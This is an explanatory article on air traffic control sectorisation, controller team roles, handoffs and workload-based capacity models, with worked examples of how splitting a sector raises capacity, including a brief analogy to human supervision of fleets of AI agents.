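# Splitting sectors, combining positions and radar–data controller teams in air traffic control

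## How airspace is divided and who works a sector

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving in good order. On an ordinary airline flight, tower controllers handle the runway, approach controllers handle the climb and descent near the airport, and controllers in a control centre handle the rest, which is nearly all of a long flight. Centre controllers follow aircraft by radar and talk to pilots by radio, often from a building far from any airport. These centres are called area control centres in Europe and air route traffic control centers in the United States, which has 22 of them according to doc.surf's *Area control center*.

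### Why one controller cannot watch it all

A controller's first duty is to keep aircraft a set distance apart, called the separation minimum. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, sets these distances in a handbook for controllers. For most centre traffic, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* gives five nautical miles horizontally, with three miles in some areas up to 23,000 feet. Controllers can instead separate aircraft by height. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* allows two suitably equipped airliners to cross one above the other with 1,000 feet between them up to flight level 410 (FL 410, or 41,000 feet on an altimeter set to a standard pressure), and 2,000 feet above that. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close a five-mile gap in under 20 seconds.

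A square of airspace 100 miles on a side could hold some 400 aircraft at a single level, spaced five miles apart, but no controller could handle that many. Each flight needs radio calls, a check against every other flight nearby, and an agreement with whoever takes it next, and only one person at a time can speak on a radio frequency. Where traffic is dense, specialists therefore base the limit on aircraft on the controller's physical and mental work, according to *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, a set of slides from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The simplest FAA method in those slides allows 36 seconds of a controller's time per flight and assumes that a sector works best with no more than 18 aircraft at once. A busy centre has far more aircraft than that in its region, so its managers have to divide them among sectors.

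### Sectors and elementary sectors

Air traffic control divides airspace into sectors. Each sector is a block with sides, a floor and a ceiling, which one controller or one small team controls as a unit on one radio frequency. Every pilot in the sector listens to that frequency, so pilots also hear the instructions the controller gives to others.

Sectors are stacked as well as set side by side. The ICAO slides show five in the region around El Paso, on the border of Texas and New Mexico. West of the city, Sector 19 runs from the ground to FL 350 and Sector 89 covers the air from FL 360 up. East of the city, Sector 20 runs from the ground to FL 260, Sector 63 from FL 270 to FL 350, and Sector 78 from FL 360 up. Approach controllers at El Paso work the air nearest the airport, beneath the two low sectors. The FAA's *Part 2. Air Route Traffic Control Centers* does not require the side boundaries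 of high and low sectors to match. It instructs centres to keep long stretches of airway inside one sector, spread the workload fairly and make sure they can merge sectors later. Planners also consider other factors, including radio and radar coverage and the amount of coordination a boundary will cause.

An elementary sector is the smallest block of airspace that a centre can open as a sector of its own. At a busy hour each elementary sector may have its own team, and overnight one team may work several of them as a combined sector. SKYbrary's *Sectorisation*, an article in an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, describes a fuller version of this practice called dynamic sectorisation, in which planners forecast the traffic and then group elementary sectors in whatever way suits it best.

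Equipment and qualifications limit this freedom. Every elementary sector needs a frequency and a working position ready for it, and when a team combines two sectors, its radios must send and receive on both frequencies. American controllers stay current on a group of related sectors, called an area of specialization, rather than on the whole centre, so a spare controller may not be qualified to work a sector in another area.

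### Who works there

A position is a working seat with defined duties. One person may hold several positions at once, which is common in quiet periods, so the number of positions does not indicate how many people are working. In the United States, a sector formally has two positions, radar and radar associate.

The executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps aircraft apart. American controllers call this the radar position or R-side. Europeans may also say radar controller, or tactical controller in the documents of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research. The planner controller, the second member of the team, coordinates with other sectors and looks further ahead. Americans call this controller the radar associate, data controller or D-side, and Europeans also say planning controller or coordinator controller.

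*Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* (FAA, 2026), part of the FAA's controller handbook, lists the duties of both controllers. Its current text took effect on 9 July. The executive controller monitors the radios and accepts automated handoffs. The planner controller works the telephone lines to other sectors, keeps the flight data in order and arranges whatever the computers cannot. But "ensure separation" comes first on both lists, and the FAA allows no absolute division of duties. A sector's tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people work it, so a controller working alone does both jobs. The team as a whole is responsible for the sector's safety.

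*Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025), a study from the German Aerospace Center, describes two controllers per sector as the usual staffing in both American and European centres. American centres plan for one to three people per sector, depending on traffic. In European centres, according to the study, working a sector alone is mostly unplanned and happens when traffic is low and too few controllers are on shift to make up a pair.

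The supervisor runs the control room floor, or one area of it, for a shift and does not talk to pilots. The job is called operations supervisor in the United States and usually shift supervisor in Europe. International standards do not define it, so it varies from country to country, but SKYbrary's *The ATC Shift Supervisor* (2022) describes its core duties. The supervisor decides who works where and when they rest, and usually has the final say on which sectors to open or merge and whether a controller may work alone.

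The traffic manager monitors demand. In an American centre this is the traffic management coordinator, and in Europe it is a flow manager, who staffs the Flow Management Position listed in the *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the body that coordinates air traffic across Europe. The *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026) from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers, defines flow management as making the best use of control capacity and bringing demand into line with it. In practice the traffic manager compares the flights that airlines have filed with the number that the open sectors can take. If the two do not match, the supervisor can change the sectors or the traffic manager can hold back flights, and they often decide together. In a European trial described in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *More efficient airspace management*, a supervisor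 and a flow manager chose the sectors using software that groups and ungroups them.

### One flight through two sectors

An airliner cruising east at FL 370 towards Midland, in West Texas, crosses Sector 89 and then Sector 78, the two high sectors on either side of El Paso. An executive controller and a planner controller work in each sector.

The airliner is still further west when the executive controller there begins the first handoff, the transfer of responsibility for an aircraft from one sector to the next. A keyboard entry sends a signal to the Sector 89 display, where a label with the airliner's call sign and altitude marks its position. The FAA's *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification* sets the rules for what follows. Someone on the Sector 89 team, usually the executive controller, checks that the label is on the right radar target. If the team needs the airliner to enter lower,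 slower or on a different heading, it must make that a condition before accepting the handoff, because acceptance gives the airliner permission to enter.

Next, the western controller tells the pilots to change to Sector 89's frequency. While they switch and call in, they are briefly out of contact with anyone on the ground, a risk that SKYbrary's *Transfer of Communication* highlights. The western controller must therefore resolve any conflict between this airliner and others in the western sector before telling the pilots to switch.

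Pilots normally change frequency before the boundary but, according to SKYbrary's *Transfer of Control* (2025), responsibility for separation usually passes at the boundary itself. So for a few miles the pilots are talking to Sector 89 while the airliner is still in the previous sector, and the Sector 89 controller cannot turn it without asking that sector's controller.

Once the airliner is inside Sector 89, the executive controller notices a second jet, also at FL 370, on a crossing track that would bring the two within three miles of each other. The controller turns the airliner slightly right, to a heading of 100 degrees, so that it passes well behind the other jet. The next sector expects the airliner on its planned route, so controllers there need to know the new heading. Where local procedures allow, the planner controller types "H100" into the last line of the airliner's label, and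 they see it on their own screens. Otherwise, someone has to phone them.

The second handoff, from Sector 89 to Sector 78, comes next. Once it begins, the Sector 89 team may not change the airliner's path, height or speed without Sector 78's spoken approval, even though the airliner is still in Sector 89 and on its frequency. Suppose the pilots now report turbulence and ask for FL 390. The executive controller can see that the level is free, at least in Sector 89, but has to wait while the planner controller calls Sector 78. Sector 78 agrees, the airliner climbs, and the pilots change frequency for the second time and cross into Sector 78, whose executive controller clears them back on to their route.

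If the turn had brought the airliner close to a third sector, the team would also have had to call that sector or keep the airliner far enough from its boundary. Without an agreement, a controller keeps aircraft two and a half miles inside the boundary. If the neighbouring controller does the same, aircraft on opposite sides stay at least five miles apart without the controllers having to speak to each other.

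The last handoff is vertical. The airliner is close enough to Midland to begin its descent, and Sector 63 lies below the floor of Sector 78 at FL 360. The Sector 78 team offers the airliner to the Sector 63 team, which checks the label and accepts, and the pilots change frequency for the third time while still above the floor. If the Sector 63 controller wants to delay the descent, the team has to tell Sector 78 as soon as possible, because the airliner is still among Sector 78's traffic until it passes through the floor.

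The supervisor and the traffic manager affected this flight only indirectly. Earlier, the traffic manager had seen how many aircraft would be high over El Paso at that hour, and the supervisor had opened Sectors 89 and 78 separately, with two people on each.

### Three ways to match staff to traffic

If sectors 89 and 78 had been combined, one team would have turned the airliner, approved its climb and sent it on to Midland, without the second handoff or the call about FL 390. But that team would also have been responsible for every other aircraft in both sectors. Supervisors face this trade-off all day and have three ways to deal with it.

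Managers can split a sector so that each team handles fewer aircraft. In January 2025, the Jacksonville centre in Florida split a sector over the Gulf that had extended from the ground up with no ceiling. Managers cut it at FL 370 and gave the upper part to a new sector. A split adds a boundary, and each flight that crosses it requires another handoff and more coordination.

Adding a second controller to a sector that had only one creates no new boundary or frequency, but it requires another qualified person, and the two must keep telling each other what they have done.

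Air traffic control units can combine sectors or positions when traffic is light or staff are short. One person or team then has to follow more aircraft, more airspace and often more than one frequency, and can lose track of the overall situation if traffic picks up again. SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* (2025) lists overload from combining sectors too early as the main risk.

Holding aircraft back remains as a last resort, and it generally means delays.

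People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software with little help, have begun to face the same choice. One person can start a large fleet of agents in minutes but can read only one result, or settle one escalation, at a time. If a second supervisor takes half the agents, the two must agree on every piece of work that involves both halves. If they share the whole fleet, each needs to know what the other has approved. If one person keeps it all, some agents will go unwatched. The comparison is loose, because a controller knows from flight plans roughly which aircraft will arrive and when, and must keep them a fixed number of miles apart, while a person with 20 agents often has no timetable and no agreed measure of how close any agent is to trouble.

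## What fills a controller's time and sets a sector's capacity

Researchers estimate a sector's capacity from the time its controllers spend on aircraft. They multiply the length of each task by how often it occurs and add the results to get the workload intensity, the fraction of available time that tasks fill. A 15-second task that occurs every 75 seconds fills a fifth of the available time.

Airspace designers often do this sum by simulation, with a separate entry for every task that every aircraft creates. The detail makes the results hard to check and the programs too cumbersome to use during a shift. In 2007 a team from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA proposed something simpler. Welch, Andrews and colleagues, in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, sorted controllers' work into four kinds and wrote the total as one equation:

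G = Gb + τt·N/T + τr·N/P + τc·B·(N² + N)/Q

| Symbol | Meaning | 2007 value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Workload intensity | at most 0.8 |
| N | Average number of aircraft in the sector | |
| Gb | Share of time that background work takes | 0.1 |
| τt | Entry and exit work for one aircraft | 15 seconds |
| T | Time an aircraft spends in the sector | 1,200 seconds |
| τr | One round of recurring work on one aircraft | 2 seconds |
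| P | Time between rounds | 300 seconds |
| τc | Work on one conflict | 50 seconds |
| B | Conflict constant, from closing speeds and miss distances | 0.28 cubic nautical miles per second |
| Q | Volume of the sector | 10,000 cubic nautical miles |

### The four kinds of work

The amount of background work doesn't depend on the number of aircraft. Controllers set up their displays, talk to the supervisor and look at weather forecasts, and the team estimated that this takes 10 percent of controllers' time.

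Entry and exit work comes up once per aircraft and includes accepting the handoff, answering the pilots' first call, reading the flight plan and making a first plan for the route. If 16 aircraft are in the sector and each stays for 20 minutes, a new one arrives every 75 seconds. At 15 seconds per aircraft, this work takes up 20 percent of the team's time. The longer aircraft stay, the fewer arrive for the same number in the sector, so designers stretch sectors along the main flow of traffic. With the 2007 values, a square sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles can take about 13 aircraft, and one four times as long as it is wide can take about 16. If managers cut a sector across the flow, each half gets as many arrivals per hour as the whole sector had, which is one reason a split less than doubles the capacity.

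While an aircraft is in the sector, controllers repeatedly scan the traffic, check that aircraft are following instructions, steer them around storms and plan their spacing. At two seconds per aircraft every five minutes, this recurring work takes 32 seconds in every 300 for 16 aircraft, or about 11 percent of a controller's time. The share depends on the number of aircraft in the sector, not on how quickly they pass through.

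Conflict work begins when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The 50 seconds cover noticing the problem, turning one aircraft, checking that the turn causes no new conflict and returning it to its route.

The number of conflicts grows with the square of the traffic because each conflict involves a pair of aircraft. Eight aircraft make 28 pairs and 16 make 120, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of possible conflicts. To estimate how often a pair comes into conflict, the team imagined a zone around each aircraft that reaches seven miles to each side and 1,000 feet above and below. The zone moves relative to another aircraft at their closing speed, which averages 440 knots. In an hour it sweeps through about 2,000 cubic nautical miles, a fifth of the sector, so each pair produces a conflict about once in five hours. The constant B is half the swept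 volume because N² counts every pair twice.

With 120 pairs, that comes to about 24 conflicts an hour. The equation gives 28 because N² slightly overstates the number of pairs and the extra N allows for traffic that rises and falls around its average. At 50 seconds each, 28 conflicts take 38 percent of the hour.

The four kinds of work together fill 79 percent of the team's time at 16 aircraft. A seventeenth aircraft would add nearly seven percentage points, raising the total to 86 percent, while the eighth added about four.

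### Why the limit is 80 percent

Controllers cannot be busy 100 percent of the time, because tasks arrive at uneven intervals. When several arrive at once, some have to wait, and the average wait grows as the team gets busier. In a simple queueing model, the average wait is four times the average length of a task when the team is busy 80 percent of the time, and nine times at 90 percent.

The 80 percent figure comes from D. K. Schmidt, who modelled a controller's work as a queue in the 1970s and ran simulations with controllers, who reported that a sector was full when their tasks took up about 80 percent of the time. Schmidt's model had only two kinds of work, routine and conflict. He found that a conflict took 55 seconds and that routine work took 28 to 46 seconds per aircraft, depending on the type of sector. With the 2007 values, routine work comes to about 23 seconds for an aircraft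 that stays 20 minutes, with 15 seconds at entry and exit and the rest in four rounds of recurring work.

Other researchers put the limit nearer 70 percent, which would lower the example sector's capacity from 16 aircraft to between 14 and 15. The difference is small because the conflict term rises so steeply at this traffic level that a few more aircraft take up a large share of the controller's time.

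Welch and colleagues checked their equation against the busiest five minutes in each of 455 sectors in and around the northeastern United States. Only ten sectors had more aircraft than the equation's limit. This gives the equation limited support, because the average peak was nine aircraft and many sectors had so little traffic that they would have stayed under almost any limit.

### The Monitor Alert rule

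The FAA's Monitor Alert system used only one of the four kinds of work that researchers debated. It warns traffic managers when the forecast number of aircraft in a sector reaches a set value. From 1995 until 2018, that value came from a table of average flight times through the sector. In the 2014 version of the table, published in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration*, the value was 5 for a sector that aircraft crossed in three minutes and 10 for one they crossed in six. The highest value was 18, for sectors that took 11 minutes or more. Centres could move the value up or down by three, or by more if traffic managers and the sector's own controllers agreed.

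The table follows from the allowance of 36 seconds per flight, which ICAO derives from a limit of 25 aircraft in 15 minutes. A sector that takes six minutes to cross can then hold 360/36, or 10 aircraft.

The rule is equivalent to the 2007 equation with everything deleted except the entry and exit term, the only one that includes transit time. It therefore attributes the whole limit to handoffs, apart from the cap of 18. It also ignores sector volume. In the airspace that Welch and colleagues studied, most sectors had values of 15 or 16 regardless of size, although 16 aircraft in 1,000 cubic nautical miles would be packed far too tightly for controllers to manage.

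Analysts also used the rule's values to estimate what new software would be worth. If handoffs set the limit on capacity, software that speeds them up should raise it a lot.

### The 2015 refit

Welch (2015) tested this in *En Route Sector Capacity Model* by fitting the equation to traffic from 2007, then the busiest year on record for American airspace. He used each sector's daily peak aircraft count on the ten busiest days at each of 20 centres. Removing approach and oceanic sectors left 8,922 sector-days.

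Because few sectors are ever full, Welch looked for sets of parameter values that put the calculated capacity above the day's peak on at least 95 percent of sector-days, instead of fitting a line through the middle of the data. A computer tried 2.56 million combinations, and from those that met the 95 percent requirement he chose the one with the smallest average gap between capacity and peak. He kept Schmidt's 80 percent limit and set background work to zero, reasoning that controllers can put off housekeeping until a peak has passed.

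The best fit gave 3.2 seconds per aircraft for handoffs and 17 seconds of recurring work per aircraft every ten minutes. Recurring work rose by 44 percent if every aircraft in the sector was climbing or descending by more than 2,000 feet. Welch could not use traffic counts to separate the time a team spends on a conflict from the speed at which the aircraft close, so he fitted the product of the two, the distance two aircraft close while the team deals with them. The fit gave 1.9 nautical miles, while the 2007 values imply about six.

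Applied to the same sector, with 16 aircraft in level flight, the two sets of values divide the team's time very differently:

| Share of the team's time | 2007 values | 2015 values |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 10.0% | 0% |
| Entry and exit | 20.0% | 4.3% |
| Recurring | 10.7% | 45.3% |
| Conflicts | 38.3% | 11.9% |
| Total | 79.0% | 61.5% |

With the 2015 values, this sector would be full at about 20 aircraft. According to Welch, handoffs make up less than 10 percent of the work in most sectors at capacity. Conflicts dominate in very small sectors near capacity, and recurring work dominates nearly everywhere else. He concluded that software designers should concentrate on monitoring, vectoring and spacing, and that faster handoffs would help little.

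He also fitted the Monitor Alert rule to the same traffic. Because the rule includes no other kind of work, each handoff had to take 26.5 seconds to account for the limit, about eight times the figure from the full equation. The average gap was 6.8 aircraft for the rule and 5.9 for the full equation. Both gaps are large because most of the sectors were far from full.

### How far the refit can be trusted

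Welch found 38 other combinations whose average gap was within one percent of the best, with handoff times from 1.6 to 5.8 seconds. In the fit with 5.8 seconds, handoffs took more time than conflicts at every level of traffic. Between the extremes of that range, the calculated capacity of some sectors with short transits differed by as much as five aircraft. One percent of the average gap is 0.06 of an aircraft, which is little reason to prefer 3.2 seconds to 5.8, although Welch regarded the best fit as reliable because the fits closest to it nearly matched it. In all of the fits within one percent, recurring work took the most time.

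Welch, Cho and colleagues had fitted the same model earlier, in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (2013), using the same ten days per centre. They got 14 seconds per handoff and 9 seconds of recurring work every ten minutes, and wrote that handoff work dominated most sectors. In an average sector with 17 aircraft, 14 seconds per handoff takes up about 27 percent of the team's time, compared with 6 percent at 3.2 seconds.

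The method changed between the two fits, though the traffic did not. Climbing and descending aircraft added to the conflict term in 2013 and to the recurring term in 2015. The 2013 team ignored sectors with little traffic, while Welch counted all sectors. He also dropped the 10 percent for background work, but that only raises the other values by the same proportion, about a seventh.

The result changes so easily because entry work and recurring work both grow with the number of aircraft, so only differences in transit time can separate them in the fit. If sectors with longer transits hold more aircraft, the fit assigns more of the work to handoffs; otherwise it assigns more to recurring tasks. The 3.2 seconds can hardly be a literal measurement, because an aircraft needs at least one radio exchange when it arrives and one when it leaves, and a single exchange lasts nine seconds in an example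 that ICAO gives from Brazil. The fit has probably counted some of the work that each arrival brings as recurring work.

The FAA's rule also affected the data because traffic managers were using it to limit the traffic that Welch counted. He thought the effect was modest because managers could adjust the values, large sectors seldom filled up, and the values for the smallest sectors were too high to limit traffic. But he suspected that this effect explained why the rule fitted slightly better than a model with recurring work alone, which had an average gap of 6.9 aircraft. The rule could also have biased the data toward the recurring-work model, because its cap of 18 limited traffic in the sectors with the longest transits, and recurring work would also produce a flat ceiling at long transit times.

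Finally, the peaks were short. On 1 July 2007 one of the busier sectors at the New York centre reached 18 aircraft, the capacity Welch calculated for it, and stayed there for 36 seconds. In the centre's 30 sectors that day, no peak above 13 aircraft lasted more than 2.2 minutes. Welch's capacity is therefore what an experienced team can handle in a short burst under good conditions. A team that had to work at that level for half an hour could not put off its background work, so its limit would be lower, but these data don't show by how much.

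The finding that handoffs alone do not set the limit holds up, but a share below 10 percent depends on how the equation treats climbing aircraft and on traffic that managers were already restricting.

### What later models do differently

The FAA has since replaced the table with a workload model that it developed with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explained that flight time did not reflect a particular sector's workload and complexity, or how they change over time. According to the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the model still supplies the starting values, which centres then adjust for their own conditions.

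The main difference is the source of the task times, which Welch inferred from traffic counts. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* reports that MITRE calibrated its model in the field and in the laboratory. MITRE had already built a similar model to help the FAA plan staffing, and the Transportation Research Board's *Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (2010) describes the eight tasks in it that aircraft actions trigger. Researchers who time handoffs and scanning separately don't need transit time to tell them apart.

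In the FAA method, as ICAO describes it, analysts use records of past traffic to add up the time controllers spend on entries, exits, altitude changes, scanning, coordination, separation, and delays such as vectoring and holding. They do this for 15-minute periods starting every minute, and set the limit at 810 of the 900 seconds, or 90 percent. Then they sort the periods by type of traffic, such as cruising or climbing, and by how much separation work it needs. They give each type its own maximum number of aircraft, and weight these maximums by how often each type occurs to get the sector's value. In ICAO's example, the maximums run from 17 to 22 aircraft and the sector's value is 20.

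The 90 percent figure applies to 15 minutes rather than an instant, so it is not a looser version of Schmidt's 80 percent. According to Lindsay (2015), MITRE's model also estimates only the radar controller's time, whereas Welch's figures, in seconds, cover the whole team's time. One weakness of the older work remains, because the maximum for each type of traffic depends on the highest count on record, which traffic managers influenced.

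Some centres handle short traffic peaks with two thresholds, as *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* explains. Traffic may exceed the lower one a few times within a set period, but exceeding the higher one even once counts as an overload.

All these methods measure time, but a controller watching two climbing aircraft converge may be working hard without touching a key. Leva and Lopez de Frutos think mental workload is probably the main limit on capacity. They point out that questionnaires and physiological measurements are impractical in a working control room, and they call for a way to calculate workload without disturbing controllers.

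The FAA also complained that the old table covered only single sectors. When a supervisor combined two, managers had to choose a value themselves, and it could exceed the usual figure by more than three aircraft. With the new method, local experts can add values for the combinations that a centre uses often.

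## Why splitting a sector adds less than double the capacity

Splitting a sector between two teams lets them handle more aircraft than one team could, but not twice as many. In the example below, the split raises capacity by about a third with the 2007 values and by nearly two thirds with the 2015 values, so how much capacity an extra team adds depends heavily on which set is more accurate.

### A cut across the flow

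Take a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that is 10,000 feet high and four times as long as it is wide, with all its traffic flying lengthwise. It measures about 156 by 39 nautical miles. An aircraft at 550 knots, the speed that Welch and colleagues assumed, crosses it in 1,020 seconds. With the limit of 0.8 on the right-hand side, the equation becomes:

0.1 + 15N/1,020 + 2N/300 + 14.1·(N² + N)/10,000 = 0.8

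The 14.1 comes from multiplying the 50 seconds of work per conflict by the conflict constant B (0.2816 before rounding). Solving the quadratic gives N = 15.6 aircraft.

Now cut the sector across the middle. Each half is 78 miles long, so the transit time falls to 510 seconds and the volume to 5,000. The equation for one half is:

0.1 + 15N/510 + 2N/300 + 14.1·(N² + N)/5,000 = 0.8

Its solution is 10.3 aircraft, or 20.6 for the two halves, which is 32 percent more than before. Further cuts in the same direction give these results:

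| Sectors | Length of each (nautical miles) | Time to cross | Aircraft per sector | Total aircraft | Entry and exit work | Conflict work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 17.0 min | 15.6 | 15.6 | 23% | 37% |
| 2 | 78 | 8.5 min | 10.3 | 20.6 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 39 | 4.3 min | 6.5 | 26.0 | 38% | 27% |
| 8 | 19.5 | 2.1 min | 3.9 | 31.2 | 46% | 22% |

Doubling the capacity of one sector requires splitting it into eight. With two controllers on each, that takes 16 people instead of two.

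After a split, every flight enters two sectors, so if entry and exit were the only work, two teams could handle no more flights per hour than one. Recurring work depends only on how many aircraft are present, so if it were the only work, the split would double the capacity. Controllers do both kinds of work, so the gain falls in between.

Conflict work falls between these extremes. Two aircraft come into conflict twice as often in half the space, so a team that can cope with N aircraft in the whole sector can cope with about N/√2 in half of it. Two such teams can together handle √2 times as many aircraft as one team working the whole sector, or 41 percent more. With the 2007 values, the gain is 32 percent because conflicts and entries make up most of the work.

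### The direction of the cut

A cut along the flow leaves two strips, each 156 miles long and 19.5 miles wide. Each flight stays in one strip, so the transit time is still 1,020 seconds and no flight needs an extra handoff. Each strip can take about 12 aircraft, for a total of 24.1. That is 3.5 more than with a cut across the flow, for the same number of controllers.

The total assumes that traffic divides evenly. If 60 percent of the aircraft fly in one strip, that strip is full when the two together hold only 20, and the advantage is lost. However, a lengthwise cut can sort traffic by direction. The average closing speed of 440 knots assumes that 72 percent of aircraft fly one way and 28 percent the other. If managers put most eastbound flights in one strip and most westbound flights in the other, fewer aircraft meet head-on. At an average closing speed of 300 knots, which Welch and colleagues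 tried for well-organised traffic, the two strips could hold 28 aircraft.

Real sectors differ in the same way. Welch and colleagues compared two sectors of nearly equal volume. The equation gives a capacity of 16.3 aircraft for one at the Washington centre, which is about 170 miles long, and 12.9 for one at the Atlanta centre, which is about 80 miles long. The Washington sector's observed peak was higher still, by two aircraft.

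A cut by altitude gives the same total as a lengthwise cut, 24.1, if every aircraft stays level, because volume halves and transit time does not change. If half of the flights climb or descend through the new boundary, the total drops to about 22.3. If all of them do, it drops to 20.6, the same as for a cut across the flow. The best height for the boundary is therefore one that few aircraft cross.

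ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025) includes questions and answers from a workshop where controllers discussed splitting sectors by altitude. A participant from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, described a split at FL 290 in her own centre. Most traffic above that level was passing straight over, while most climbs and descents needed coordination only below it. After the split, the lower sector's controllers no longer had overflights calling in while they sorted out crossing traffic. Vern Payne, answering for the FAA, said another advantage was that each team keeps the full width of the airspace, so aircraft can still go around storms. He did not think climbing flights required much coordination, because the lower team can climb an aircraft to the top of its sector and send the handoff electronically. That removes most of the phone calls, but the upper team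 still has to accept the aircraft and answer its first call.

Balancing the two halves of a sector can conflict with choosing a good direction for the cut. In *Towards Simplified Optimal Sector Splitting*, Sedov, Polishchuk and Josefsson proved that an airspace with no inward corners always has at least one straight cut that gives both halves the same average number of aircraft and the same daily peak. For each position of one end of the cut on the outer boundary, exactly one position of the other end equalises the averages. If the first end slides around the boundary until the cut is reversed, the left and right sectors swap, so the difference between their peaks changes sign. That difference changes by one aircraft at a time, so it must be zero somewhere along the way.

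On a busy day of flights over Sweden, the method separated the crowded south from the emptier north without human help. But it counts aircraft and ignores where they are going, except for a rule that no flight may run along the cut. In the example sector, a cut down the middle and a cut across the middle could both be perfectly balanced, yet one leaves room for 3.5 more aircraft than the other. Sedov and colleagues often found several balanced cuts for the same airspace and suggested using another criterion to choose between them. The number of flights that cross the boundary would be a good one.

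### The same cut with the 2015 values

Appendix B of Welch's 2015 report sets out the equation with no background work. The conflict term is twice the 1.9 miles that two aircraft close during a conflict, multiplied by the seven miles and 1,000 feet of the protected zone, which comes to 4.38 cubic nautical miles. For the uncut sector, with all aircraft level, the equation is:

3.2N/1,020 + 17N/600 + 4.38·(N² + N)/10,000 = 0.8

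This gives 19.7 aircraft for the undivided sector. If the sector is cut across the flow, each half can take 16.1, for a total of 32.3, a gain of 64 percent. A lengthwise cut gives a total of 33.9, so the direction of the cut hardly matters any more.

| | 2007 values | 2015 values |
|---|---|---|
| One sector | 15.6 | 19.7 |
| Two, cut across the flow | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| Two, cut along the flow | 24.1 | 33.9 |

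Shorter handoffs explain about a third to a half of the difference in gain between the two sets of values. A handoff takes 15 seconds in the 2007 values and 3.2 seconds in the 2015 values. Using 3.2 seconds in the 2007 values raises the gain from 32 to 42 percent, and using 15 seconds in the 2015 values lowers it from 64 to 47 percent. The rest of the difference comes from the smaller share of conflict work in the 2015 values and the larger share of recurring work, which splitting a sector does not duplicate.

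Payne said that the FAA's allowance of 36 seconds per flight came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. Leaving conflicts aside, a flight through the undivided sector takes 22 seconds of work with the 2007 values and 32 seconds with the 2015 values. Neither is far enough from 36 to rule out that set of values, so the stopwatch timing doesn't settle which set is right. The decision whether to split a sector depends on how much of the time spent on a flight the next team has to spend again.

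The time spent on radio calls gives a rough check on the total of 32 aircraft for the two halves. At 16.1 aircraft per half, a new one arrives every 32 seconds, so two nine-second exchanges with each take up 57 percent of the time on the frequency. The 2015 values allow only 10 percent for all entry and exit work. If the sector were split into eight, the 2015 values would put nine aircraft in each piece, with a new one arriving every 14 seconds and needing 18 seconds of calls, so no team could work it by voice. Text messages between controllers and pilots would relieve the frequency, but the total of 32 is still better treated as an upper bound than as a forecast. Welch's fit probably counted some arrival work as recurring work, and the calculation would then treat work that both teams must do as work they can share.

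Both sets of values also leave out some of the drawbacks of a boundary, such as waiting for another team's approval and errors made at the boundary. *User-Efficient Airspace Boundary Specification for Air Traffic Control Facilities (2013)*, a MITRE paper, cites earlier research which found that coordination between controllers was the second-largest source of complexity in their work, after the number of flights that need instructions. Splitting a sector reduces the number of those flights each team handles but increases coordination.

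### Few aircraft per team

Welch and colleagues found that capacity grows roughly with the square root of volume. With the 2007 values, the capacity of sectors with the same height and four-to-one shape is 8.0 aircraft at 2,500 cubic nautical miles, 15.6 at 10,000 and 28.6 at 40,000. Each step multiplies the volume by four and the capacity by a little under two. Conflicts produce this pattern for the reason given earlier. Entry work does too, because a sector with four times the area is twice as long, so aircraft take twice as long to cross it.

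Small sectors can therefore be very dense while each team handles few aircraft. The densest sector in the northeastern United States was also the smallest, a block of 58 cubic nautical miles at the Boston centre. It peaked at one aircraft, equivalent to 172 per 10,000 cubic nautical miles. The region's high-altitude airspace as a whole peaked at fewer than four aircraft per 10,000 cubic nautical miles. A full sector needs about the same team whatever its size, so each controller handles fewer aircraft when sectors are smaller.

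With the 2015 values, capacity levels off as sectors get larger. A sector of 40,000 cubic nautical miles can take about 24 aircraft, and no sector, however long, can take more than 28, because recurring work alone would then fill the team's time. If that is right, splitting a very large sector nearly doubles its capacity, and only splitting smaller sectors adds much less.

Planners cannot add the capacities of two sectors to get the capacity of the two combined. In the example, a supervisor who merged the halves and kept their total of 20.6 would allow five aircraft too many. Planners also cannot halve a combined figure to get the capacity of each part. The capacities depend on which way the boundary runs and how many flights cross it, so SKYbrary advises a separate capacity figure for every configuration.

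### What extra sectors bought at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and northwest Germany. It records which sectors are open and where every flight is, minute by minute. Wangnick, who works there, analysed the records from 2011 to 2019 in *ACC Capacity, Cost and Overload Avoidance Trade-Offs*.

The centre divides its airspace into three groups. Brussels and Hannover have eight elementary sectors each, and DECO has six. Teams of two can work these sectors in many combinations. For example, four Brussels teams might divide the west by height and the east by a vertical boundary. Supervisors adjust the configuration about every half hour.

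Average traffic per sector was highest when a group was open as two sectors. Each further sector raised the average number of aircraft in the group by less than the previous one. In 2017 the centre tried a seventh Brussels sector by adding a third layer in the east, and the group's average traffic was lower than with six. A similar third layer in DECO, which has more airspace to divide, raised that group's average above 50 aircraft in 2019.

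Wangnick took the Brussels result as a sign that splitting was reaching its limit in the densest airspace, and that reducing delays there required more capacity per sector instead of more staff. The averages support this only indirectly, because they measure the traffic handled instead of the maximum possible. Supervisors may also have opened the seventh sector on days that were unusual in other ways.

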